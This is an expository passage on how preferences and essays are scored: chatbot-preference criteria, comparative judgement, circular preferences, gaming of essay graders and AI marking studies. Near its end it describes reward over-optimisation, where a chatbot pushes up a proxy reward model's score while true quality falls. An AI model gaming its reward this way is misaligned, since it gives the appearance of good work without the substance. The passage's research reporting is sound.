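Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for the main criteria behind people's choices between chatbot answers. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the likely reasons behind each one. The model produced 4,469 different reasons and then grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons, and report that these capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

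The 89% seems to be how often the model gave a reason from one of the 21 categories. It is not a share of variation, as the 84% in the five-criterion example was. In the researchers' tables, those categories contain 2,752 of the 4,469 different reasons, or 62%. A count of reasons also can't show how well the categories predict choices. Someone could cite clarity to explain a preference for almost any answer, so a very common category can still be little help in predicting which answer people will choose.

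Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain why others had preferred certain answers. They selected the model's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. This shows the model's reasons are plausible, but people who explain a stranger's choice may miss the real reason, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers missed the real reasons for their own choices.

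The categories carry some separate information about chatbots. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for conciseness, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall but 14th for conciseness. Someone who wanted short answers would rank the chatbots differently.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, tested how well a few features predict which of two answers people choose. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the differences between the answers with a few features from a fixed list, such as whether one uses emojis or refuses the request. The list for each dataset had 32 features, and about four applied to a typical pair. On average across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

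A few readable features account for much, but not all, of what a reward model can predict. Four scores may still not be enough for every answer, because the features that distinguish two answers vary from pair to pair. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, where accuracy would have mattered more. The same feature could also help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. For example, Reddit users liked flippant jokes, while people who compared answers for one of Anthropic's datasets disliked them.

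Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair are safe, people's choices won't show that they care about safety, even if they all consider it essential. The number of dimensions in preference data therefore depends partly on the source of the answers. In one dataset, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In another, a single model wrote answers meant to express diverse values, which differed more in content.

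### When a list stops growing

Xie and colleagues' list of criteria, which stopped growing at about 60, seems to be stronger evidence that preferences have few dimensions. But the way they measured growth would make almost any list level off. They represented the meaning of each criterion as a vector, or list of numbers, and calculated how much variety a set of criteria contained. If the vectors have length 1, as is usual, n completely unrelated criteria have a variety of

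(n/2) × ln(1 + 4/n)

If no two criteria had anything in common, the measure would be 1.68 for ten criteria, 1.94 for 60 and 1.996 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 2. So 60 unrelated criteria would reach 97% of the maximum. In the actual data, adding more criteria eventually reduced the measure, which requires some overlap. This shows that later criteria resembled earlier ones in meaning, but they could still have affected some judgements.

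Xie and colleagues' other experiments give a better idea of how much the criteria overlap. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench2 was 75.6% without a rubric and 82.3% with the selected criteria. Criteria chosen at random from the same pool gave 79.1%, about half of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from having any sensible criteria. Yet removing any one of the five headings lowered accuracy on another test by 3.7 to 7.1 points, so the headings were not interchangeable.

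### Rare criteria that decide a case

High correlations between criteria matter less when a small difference can change a decision. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and also give an overall score. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three ratings into an overall score. Under a simplified model of how the conference accepts papers, nearly 16% of decisions would have been different if every reviewer had combined their own ratings that way. Some reviewers may have weighted the criteria unusually, but others may have noticed something that none of the three covers, such as a copied experiment.

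A criterion can also decide a case while explaining very little of the variation. Suppose a chatbot's answers to medical questions vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error that should cost it 5 points. If the errors are unrelated to the rest of the answer's quality, they add a variance of

0.001 × 0.999 × 5² = 0.025

which is only 2.4% of the total. A developer could ignore dangerous errors and still have a score that explained 97.6% of the variation. But in a million answers, about 1,000 would get scores that were 5 points too high, and these are the answers that could hurt someone.

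The same error would probably not have made Vodrahalli and colleagues' list. In about 0.2% of comparisons between such answers, one of the two would contain a dangerous error, well below their 1% cutoff. None of their 21 categories is about safety. Their instructions also asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, which would have made it less likely to mention danger. Xie and colleagues similarly warn that criteria drawn from general conversations may miss what matters in specialised areas such as adversarial safety, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

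Common preferences can also be the wrong ones to follow. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, and in many of these cases the other answer contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on the data chose correctly in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing people's choices in the 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest raised the figure to 46.2%, with no loss on the other tests. The original choices accurately recorded people's votes but were a poor guide to how much weight safety should have.

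People who favour a short list can accept all this and add an entry for dangerous errors, as HealthBench's doctor-written criteria do with negative points. They would then be choosing criteria for their consequences, and could no longer leave one out because it explains little of the variation. Testing whether graders can spot the error would take some effort, though. If it occurs in one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no examples, so developers would have to look for examples or write their own.

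## Whether comparing two works loses less than rating each

In comparative judgement, graders read two essays side by side and say which is better, without using criteria or scales. A teacher who prefers the street essay to a neat essay with thin reasons doesn't have to decide whether it deserves a 4 or a 5, or how many points to deduct for its organisation. Supporters of the method think people choose between essays more consistently than they mark them. But each choice records only which essay the grader preferred, and turning many choices into scores assumes that all the essays can be placed on one scale.

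### From Thurstone to Pollitt

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that a thing makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. The less the curves for two things overlap, the more often people choose the same one, so the share of times they choose it shows how far apart the centres of the curves are. The Bradley–Terry model works similarly, with a curve of nearly the same shape and a simpler formula.

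According to Holmes, Black and Morin's *Marking reliability studies 2017*, researchers used the method from the 1990s to compare standards between exams, and Alastair Pollitt began to promote it as an alternative to marking in the early 2000s. One argument for it comes from the psychologist Donald Laming, who held that nobody makes truly absolute judgements. On this view, an examiner who gives an essay 14 out of 20 is comparing it with a standard in their head, and a second essay in front of them would be a steadier standard.

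Judges don't have to compare every pair, which for 100 essays would mean 4,950 comparisons. A common guideline, according to *Comparative judgement in education research* (2023), is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are works, or 1,000 for 100 essays. A computer then fits the scores. It gives each essay i a strength wᵢ, which is e raised to the power of its score, and keeps updating the strengths with the formula

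wᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)]

where Wᵢ is the number of comparisons essay i won and nᵢⱼ is the number of times judges compared it with essay j.

Suppose judges compare each pair of three essays ten times. A beats B seven times and C eight times, and B beats C six times. If every strength starts at 1, A's first update is 15 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5, while B's is 0.9 and C's is 0.6. After more rounds the strengths settle, and the scores are 1.33 for A, 0.44 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that A would beat B 7.1 times in ten and C 7.9 times, and that B would beat C 6.1 times. The predictions are close to the real results but don't match them exactly, because all three predicted win rates are calculated from only two gaps between scores.

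### What one choice can carry

A choice between two essays gives at most one bit of information. A hundred essays can be ordered in 100! ways, so identifying one order takes log₂(100!), or 524.8 bits. Judges therefore need at least 525 comparisons to rank 100 essays, even if they never make a mistake and each result is equally likely to go either way. The guideline's 1,000 comparisons are less than twice this minimum, and some will pair essays so different in quality that the result is predictable and adds little information. That is enough to place most essays roughly, but not to establish the exact order of all 100.

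A choice between two works also leaves out how much better one seemed than the other. Suppose a reader's ratings have a reliability of .31, as in Diederich and colleagues' study. By the formula for a single rating, the difference between the reader's ratings of two essays gives 0.27 bits of information about the difference in their shared merit. If the reader reports only which essay made the better impression, that falls to about 0.16 bits. Comparing two works therefore loses more than rating them, unless people judge more accurately when they see the works side by side. Even if they don't, comparing may be worthwhile if it is quick enough for judges to make many more judgements.

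Comparing two essays removes differences in harshness, since a harsh judge is harsh on both, and it prevents judges from crowding their marks into the middle of the scale. But a school can also correct ordinary marks for both habits.

### Reliability and adaptive pairing

Comparative judgement appeared very reliable in early results. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of .97 when 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays. Holmes and colleagues note that the scores correlated at only .63 with the marks the essays had received in the ordinary way. Inconsistent marking could explain much of the gap, but the reliability figure of .97 was also doubtful.

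Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which a computer matches essays that have similar scores so far, because close contests are the most informative. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in the fitted scores that doesn't look like error:

(variance of the scores − average squared error of a score) / variance of the scores

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can push this figure above .8 even when the data are random. If judges decide by tossing coins, an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck will then meet other early winners. It will lose about half of these contests, but losing to a high-scoring essay lowers its score only slightly, so its score stays high. The scores spread out, and the formula treats this spread as real differences in quality.

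The same thing happened in an experiment with real GCSE English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of .97, which fell to .84 after a correction based on comparing every pair in a sample of the essays. Non-adaptive pairing gave .72, but its scores agreed slightly better with other measures of the students' ability. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive.

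Comparative judgement can still be reliable without adaptive pairing. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several fields and found that ten comparisons per work are generally enough. They also concluded that the usual reliability figure is a reasonable guide to whether separate groups of judges would agree, but that researchers should aim for .8 instead of the customary .7. Because these figures describe the pooled choices of many judges, they should be compared with the average mark from a panel, not with one teacher's mark.

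### Marking, ranking and comparing the same answers

Holmes and colleagues made a fairer comparison in research that Ofqual published in 2018. They used 60 answers to each of three AS-level history questions. Six to eight examiners had already marked the answers with an ordinary mark scheme. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners then looked at pairs of answers and chose the better one in each pair. The same examiners also ranked all 60 answers, using as reference points a few that a senior examiner had already ranked.

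The three methods produced very similar orders. On average, the order from the pairs correlated at .85 with the order from the marks and .90 with that from direct ranking. All three methods predicted the students' results on their other history paper about equally well, with average correlations of .56 to .58. Individual examiners agreed no better when they ranked answers (.52) than when they marked them (.53).

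Comparison may have saved time. Each choice took five minutes on average and covered two answers. For one of the questions, each answer had to appear in about 4.2 comparisons, or ten and a half minutes of judging, to predict the other paper as well as one examiner's marks did. Matching two examiners' marks took five comparisons, or twelve and a half minutes, compared with about half an hour for double marking. But Holmes and colleagues assumed that marking takes about as long as ranking, and with so few comparisons the scores were close to breaking down.

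They also describe an experiment by Tom Benton and Tom Gallacher that helps explain why comparative judgement works. Judges had compared pairs of GCSE English essays, and 17 examiners had marked the same essays. Benton and Gallacher replaced each judge's choices with artificial ones, choosing whichever essay in each pair a particular examiner had marked higher. Scores fitted to these artificial choices predicted students' results on related tests at least as well as scores fitted to the real ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from pooling many people's opinions, not from seeing two essays together. In this experiment, comparison predicted results about as well as double marking but took about as long as triple marking.

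### Lawyers and AI judges

Recent research on legal work is much more favourable to comparison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, using different prompts for each level. Practising lawyers then scored responses with rubrics and chose the better response in pairs. The ranking of the levels based on the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of .91 with the intended order, compared with .15 for the ranking based on their rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

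Much of this gap comes from pooling, which can turn a small advantage in each judgement into a large one in the final order. Individual choices favoured the better response 67% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54% of the time. The lawyers made 1,530 choices, 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If lawyers who are right 67% of the time make their mistakes independently, a majority of 17 will be right more than 90% of the time. The rubrics may also have been unusually ill-suited to the differences that the prompts produced, because they award points for particular elements of a response.

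*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) tested AI judges on 136 pairs of comments on students' essays. A language model agreed with experts' preferences on 91.9% of the pairs when it used a detailed rubric, but on 78.7% when it compared the comments directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that on US law exams, an AI judge that used a rubric to compare answers did only as well as one that used the rubric to score each answer separately. A good rubric can apparently matter more than the choice between comparing and scoring.

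*SoK* reports that AI judges comparing works are biased by length and by the order in which they see the answers. To counter the order bias, Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, showed each pair of essays in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. One small model, Mistral-7B, changed its verdict with the order on 51.4% of pairs. Even so, scores fitted to the models' choices usually matched human marks better than marks the models gave directly. On one large set of school essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was .65 when it compared essays and .51 when it marked them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This measure also penalises marks that are consistently too high or too low, so part of the improvement may come from stretching the fitted scores to cover the whole marking scale.

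Schools in England now use AI comparisons on a large scale. In 2025 the company No More Marking tested them on writing by 5,251 Year 7 pupils, aged 11 or 12. The company's *So, can AI assess writing?* reports that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 choices by teachers, while teachers in the previous year's assessment had agreed with one another 87% of the time. In a trial with younger pupils, described in the company's *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?*, the AI agreed with 82% of teachers' choices. When the company reviewed the ten biggest disagreements in the Year 7 trial, it blamed all of them on the teachers, some of whom had clicked the wrong button or let handwriting influence them.

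No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the system had assessed nearly half a million pieces of writing by February 2026. The company says the remaining errors arise because the AI sometimes improves pupils' writing when it transcribes their handwriting. The company is reporting on its own product, but the agreement rates come from thousands of teachers' decisions. They show that an AI can reproduce most of teachers' choices, but the trials didn't include AI marks for the same essays, so we can't tell whether its accuracy comes from comparing.

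### Whether one person's choices go in circles

Fitting scores to choices makes sense only if the choices follow a single order. Consistent preferences can be represented by giving each option one score, but some people's preferences seem to run in circles. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

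May's students could have reached this result by choosing whichever partner was better in two of the three respects. A grader who compared essays in the same way would also go round in circles:

| Essay | Argument | Organisation | Language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Street essay | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Essay B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Essay C | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The street essay beats B on argument and language, B beats C on argument and organisation, and C beats the street essay on organisation and language. The circular preferences May found were probably not just due to carelessness, because careless choices should produce circles in both directions, and all the students' circles went the same way. The students' majority votes also formed a circle, although 45 of the 62 students had consistent preferences.

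In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky produced circular preferences by making some differences hard to notice. He offered people five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. He showed each chance as the shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. People tended to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. A grader comparing a series of essays might similarly ignore small differences in argument and prefer each essay to the one before because it was better organised, but still prefer the first to the last because its argument was obviously stronger.

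Tversky's evidence is weaker than it first appeared. He had picked eight people out of 18 because they seemed likely to have circular preferences, and they often changed their minds when they saw the same pair again. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the results with a more suitable statistical test and found clear evidence of circular preferences in only one of the eight. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober showed that most such data, including results from a new experiment, fit people who have a consistent order in mind at any given moment, even if that order changes over time.

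Changes of mind can make someone's preferences look circular, but only up to a limit. Any consistent order of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so however often someone switches between orders, the percentages of the time they express each preference can add up to no more than 200%. If the total is higher, at least some of the person's preferences were circular at the time. None of these experiments used essays, so they don't show how often graders have circular preferences, but they suggest that truly circular preferences are less common than Tversky's results implied.

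### The loop test

A single score can fail even when nobody's preferences are circular. The test uses log-odds, which for a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split has log-odds of 0, and a 73% chance has log-odds of 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B are a − b, the difference between their scores. The differences around a loop always cancel:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

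Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this works in both directions. If the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, scores exist that reproduce every win rate exactly. Setting one work's score to 0 and adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to another work gives the other work's score, which is the same whichever chain is used.

Suppose A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A two thirds of the time. The log-odds of each result are ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08 instead of zero. The model fits best when it gives all three works the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, which loses about 0.08 bits per comparison. The percentages add up to exactly 200%, so three graders with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this result, as would one grader who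 used each order a third of the time.

Win rates can also fail the loop test without forming a circle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A and C split evenly, the log-odds around the loop add up to about 2 rather than 0.

### Right majorities, wrong order

Xing argues that people's limited attention can make win rates fail the test. Two answers may split the votes because they are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few people notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair are the real difference in quality multiplied by the attention people give it, plus any bias towards a familiar format or the answer shown first.

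Suppose the true scores of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same structure, so readers can compare them line by line and easily spot what is wrong with C. A takes a different approach, which makes it hard to compare with either. With no other bias, the results might be:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
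| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, not 0. If people compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because the fitted order follows average win rates. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because it beats C so often.

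Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the wrong order more certain. In this example, developers could correct the order by recording only the majority's choice for each pair, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, because A would then have two wins and B one. That wouldn't help if the majority chose the wrong answer because too few people noticed the important difference. Choices alone can't show whether a close vote reflects equal quality or poor attention.

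Comparisons, too, need more votes when judges are less attentive. To identify the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's bound requires at least 21 votes when the log-odds are 0.4. If attention falls to a quarter of that level, the minimum rises to 325. Giving judges more time, or help in checking facts, may therefore be a better use of money than hiring more of them.

### How large the loops are in real votes

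Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena. After he removed ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. He divided the variation in the log-odds into a part that a single score for each chatbot could explain and a part that went round in loops.

The loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation. Some loops would appear by chance because each pair had a limited number of votes. But in simulations where a single score was correct, loops accounted for only 2.5% on average, and a result as high as 4.2% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The excess was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer may take more attention.

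The loops are real but small. After allowing for chance, Xing estimates that a single score loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly a sixtieth of the loss in the circle of 2/3 majorities. One number per chatbot therefore summarises these votes very well. One number per answer might not work as well, because the votes for each pair of chatbots cover many different questions, and loops on individual questions could cancel out. Pooling different people and questions can also create loops, so poor attention may not be the cause.

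### Why richer features expose more circles

A reward model can miss a circle if its descriptions of the works don't distinguish them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) illustrate this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* with three answers whose win rates form the circle of 2/3 majorities. Suppose the model describes each answer only by whether it cites evidence, and A and C do but B does not. The model then has to give A and C the same score. On average, A and C beat B exactly half the time, so the circle disappears. If the model also records whether each answer is polite, and only B and C are, then all three answers have different descriptions and no set of scores can match the win rates.

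Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. Embedding loss is the error from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost is the error from forcing the remaining preferences into one order. In the example, the model with one feature has no agreement cost and an embedding loss of about 0.08 bits per comparison between different answers. Adding the second feature removes the embedding loss but creates an equal agreement cost.

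In tests with artificial data, people's ratings of jokes and their rankings of sushi, embedding loss again fell and agreement cost rose as the models used more features. The total was often lowest with a moderate number of features, and Dong and colleagues conclude that richer descriptions can make a reward model worse. But a model with more features can always ignore the extra ones, so with ideal training its total error should never rise. The increase they observed probably comes from how the models were built and trained. Their analysis explains more convincingly why adding features can't remove all the error, because once a model can distinguish the answers, any remaining circles are in the preferences themselves.

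### Models that allow circles

General preference models avoid the problem by predicting the result for each pair directly, without first giving each answer a score. In 2025 Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a version that describes each answer by a list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two, which place the answer at a point on a plane. If A is at (a₁, a₂) and B is at (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that A beats B are

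a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 0.89, each beats the next two thirds of the time. Two numbers per answer are enough to reproduce this cycle exactly. They are coordinates, not ratings of two criteria, and neither means anything by itself.

When preferences form a circle, no answer is best, so a general preference model can't be used to pick one. Rémi Munos and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers look for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example, a chatbot would give each of A, B and C a third of the time. Always giving A would be worse, since a rival that always gave C would beat it two thirds of the time. A chatbot can vary its answers like this, but a college with one place left has to choose one applicant, and drawing lots would be hard to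 defend to the rejected applicants.

### What choices hide about strength of preference

Even choices that fit a single ranking perfectly may not show how much people care about each one. Suppose a company is choosing between two chatbots. When asked about a medicine, the first gives the right dose and the second gives a dangerous one. When asked for a cover letter, the second writes slightly better prose. Each chatbot wins one comparison, so the company can't tell from the choices that the first is better. The choices could have been the same if the medical answers had differed only in style and the first chatbot's cover letter had contained a serious fabrication, but then the second chatbot would have been better.

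Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum proved in 2025 that no method that relies only on choices between two options can reliably find the chatbot people would prefer overall. Gaps between Bradley–Terry scores don't solve this, because they measure how predictably people choose rather than how much they care.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for one answer instead of another. Chatbots trained with this information did better on some tests than chatbots trained on choices alone. Money is an imperfect measure of how much an improvement matters, because a rich person may care less about it than a poor person and still offer more. The company could instead ask people to choose between packages, such as a right dose with a clumsy letter and a wrong dose with an elegant one. Each choice would still give at most one bit of information, but it would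 show which difference matters more.

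## What happens when a score is predicted or optimised

A score can rank ordinary essays well and still fail once people try to raise it, because many different essays get the same score. Suppose a grading program gives 500 essays a 6, and only five of them are long, fluent nonsense. A 6 is then strong evidence that an essay is good. If another 500 students learn to write the same kind of nonsense, about half of the 6s go to bad essays, although the program hasn't changed.

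### From counting commas to the SAT

Ellis Page built the first well-known essay-grading program in the 1960s. He distinguished the qualities readers care about, such as style, from things a computer could count, such as commas, total words and average word length. The program measured how strongly each count correlated with the marks people had given to a set of essays, then used those correlations to predict the marks of new essays. Its predictions agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. Practised writers use more commas, so counting commas helps predict marks even though commas don't make an essay good. This works as long as nobody adds commas to raise a mark.

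Surface features can also predict marks when people do the grading. In 2005 the SAT, an American college entrance test, added a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at MIT, compared the length and grade of 54 sample essays that the College Board had published. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports that the shortest essays, at about 100 words, got a 1 and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman said that anyone who graded the samples by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. He also found factual errors in top-scoring essays, and the official guide told graders to ignore such errors. One essay with a 6 put the start of the American Civil War in late 1862, over a year too late.

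College Board officials replied that the link with length was weaker than Perelman claimed. They said graders also rewarded good short essays, and that the Board should have published some. The Board's researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw then checked 2,820 real essays for *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* and found a correlation of .62 between word count and score, so length accounted for 39% of the variation. One essay of 220 words got 11 out of 12, and one of 329 words got full marks. At that correlation, someone who predicted the score from the word count would be off by more than a point over a quarter of the time. Perelman's samples probably exaggerated the link because the Board had chosen them to illustrate each grade.

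Even so, .62 is a strong relationship for something as easy to change as length. Kobrin and colleagues point out that a writer needs some length to develop a point of view, so graders may have been rewarding the development rather than the length. Their data can't settle this, so they suggest an experiment in which graders mark essays that make the same points with the same examples but differ in length.

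Perelman coached 16 students who were retaking the test after mediocre essay scores, according to Todd Balf's 2014 article in the *New York Times Magazine*. He told them to include plenty of detail, true or not, and to use impressive words and ready-made quotations. Fifteen then scored above the 90th percentile. Luck and practice alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement, although there was no comparison group and students who retake a test after a poor result tend to improve anyway.

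### The contest between machines and people

In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine grading programs with human graders on eight sets of school essays from six American states. They concluded that the programs' scores were similar to the human graders' scores. The journalist Michael Winerip told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that the programs might have been slightly more consistent than people.

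Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the data don't support the conclusion. In five of the eight sets, the average response was 99 to 173 words long, closer to a paragraph than an essay. Graders had scored four of the sets only on whether students understood a text. The researchers had also removed all the paragraph breaks, which made development and organisation hard for a program to judge.

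Perelman's most serious objection is that Shermis and Hamner measured human consistency by comparing two graders with each other, but compared the programs with a final score, which in four of the sets was the higher of the two graders' scores. Suppose each grader independently has a 60% chance of giving an essay a 3 and a 40% chance of giving it a 4. The two graders agree 52% of the time. At least one of them gives a 4 in 64% of cases, so a program that always gives this essay a 4 will match the higher score more often than the graders match each other.

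Comparing the program with a single grader would not be entirely fair either. A program that always gives this essay a 3 matches one grader 60% of the time, while two graders match each other only 52% of the time. The program matches more often because it always gives the most likely score, while each grader's scores include some random variation. A program can therefore agree with graders more often than they agree with one another without judging the writing any better.

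Perelman also built a program called the BABEL Generator, which writes incoherent essays full of the features that grading programs count. He reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that several grading programs gave these essays high scores. Researchers at ETS responded by developing a warning that flags such essays. Perelman replied that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student could use the generator during a test. The warning also detects only one kind of nonsense, and a student who pads a sensible essay with long words may not set it off.

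### Three AI models and 761 essays

Modern language models don't rely on a fixed list of counts, so they might avoid these problems. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 study led from the University of Cambridge, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tried 27 sets of instructions for each model, varying how much of the rubric they gave it and whether they told it how marks were usually distributed. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best instructions for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

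| University | Essays | Same degree band as human mark | Average difference (out of 100) | Agreement (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | .61 | .65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | .42 | .50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | .33 | .36 |

British universities group marks into bands, from First down to Fail. At Cambridge, the AI marks agreed with the human ones nearly as well as two human markers would be expected to, but agreement was lower at the other two universities. OPRAISE suggests that differences in assignments, students and marking customs may explain why the universities' results differed, and advises universities to test any system on their own essays before using it.

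The models were much more consistent with themselves and each other. When they re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. At least two of the three models chose the same band for more than 99% of all the essays, but all three agreed on only 56%. Agreement between the models isn't evidence that their marks are right, because they may all favour the same qualities in an essay, as graders from one school of thought might.

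The AI seems to give higher marks for elaborate language. Its marks rose with essay length, sentence complexity, the use of connecting words and, most of all, range of vocabulary. These relationships were weak, but they were almost absent from the human marks. A student who knew this could raise an AI mark by writing more and using more varied words.

The 25 staff and students in the focus groups tolerated disagreement between human markers more readily than disagreement between people and AI, and many valued being read by someone who knew them. The study's advisers wanted people to keep the final say over marks. OPRAISE stresses that its figures apply only to the three models it tested, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

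### How much of the pull to the middle is real

All three models marked towards the middle. On average, they gave several points less to essays that people had marked 75, and several points more to essays that people had marked 50. OPRAISE calls this a bias, but a perfect judge would also show some of this pattern.

Human marks contain luck as well as merit, and an essay with a very high mark has usually had good luck. If marks average μ and have a reliability of ρ, the average merit of essays with a human mark of H is

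μ + ρ(H − μ)

Suppose marks average 62 and have a reliability of .6. Essays marked 75 then have an average merit of 62 + 0.6 × 13, or 69.8. On average, a perfect judge or a second human marker would mark them about five points lower than the first marker did. So the gap between AI and human marks at the extremes doesn't by itself show that AI marks differently from people.

The spread of the marks is a better test. Ordinary human markers spread their marks about as widely as each other, but the AI marks were less spread out. OPRAISE measured this with a compression score, where 1 means the AI marks are as spread out as the human marks. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

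An accurate predictor should compress its marks. If its marks correlate with the human marks at r, it minimises the average squared error by spreading them r times as widely as the human marks. The rank correlations in the table suggest ideal spreads of roughly .65, .50 and .36. If the compression score is a ratio of standard deviations, every model at Manchester Metropolitan spread its marks more widely than the ideal, since none scored below 0.47, and so did Claude at Nottingham. Gemini at Cambridge seems to have spread its marks too narrowly. This comparison is rough, because the correlations describe the models' combined marks and the compression scores describe single models. But it suggests that noisy marks and imperfect prediction could explain most of the compression.

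If marks average 62 with a standard deviation of 8, about 16% of essays reach the 70 needed for a First. A predictor that has a correlation of .5 with those marks, and the spread that minimises its error, would give Firsts to only about 2%. A university could stretch the predicted marks to match the human spread. This would restore the number of Firsts without changing the order of the essays, but the typical error would rise from 6.9 points to 8. A student whose essay truly deserves 75 is also worse off with the cautious predictor than with a second human marker, because the human's errors go in both directions while the predictor will tend to underrate the best essays.

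### Reward over-optimisation

When developers train a chatbot to raise its score from a reward model, they apply the kind of pressure that Perelman put on the SAT, but on a far larger scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people because human judgements would have cost too much. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly, and checked how the large model scored those answers.

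At first both scores rose. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the stand-in's score fell, which researchers call over-optimisation. In the simplest version, called best-of-n, a chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues found that the stand-in's score followed the formula

d(α − βd)

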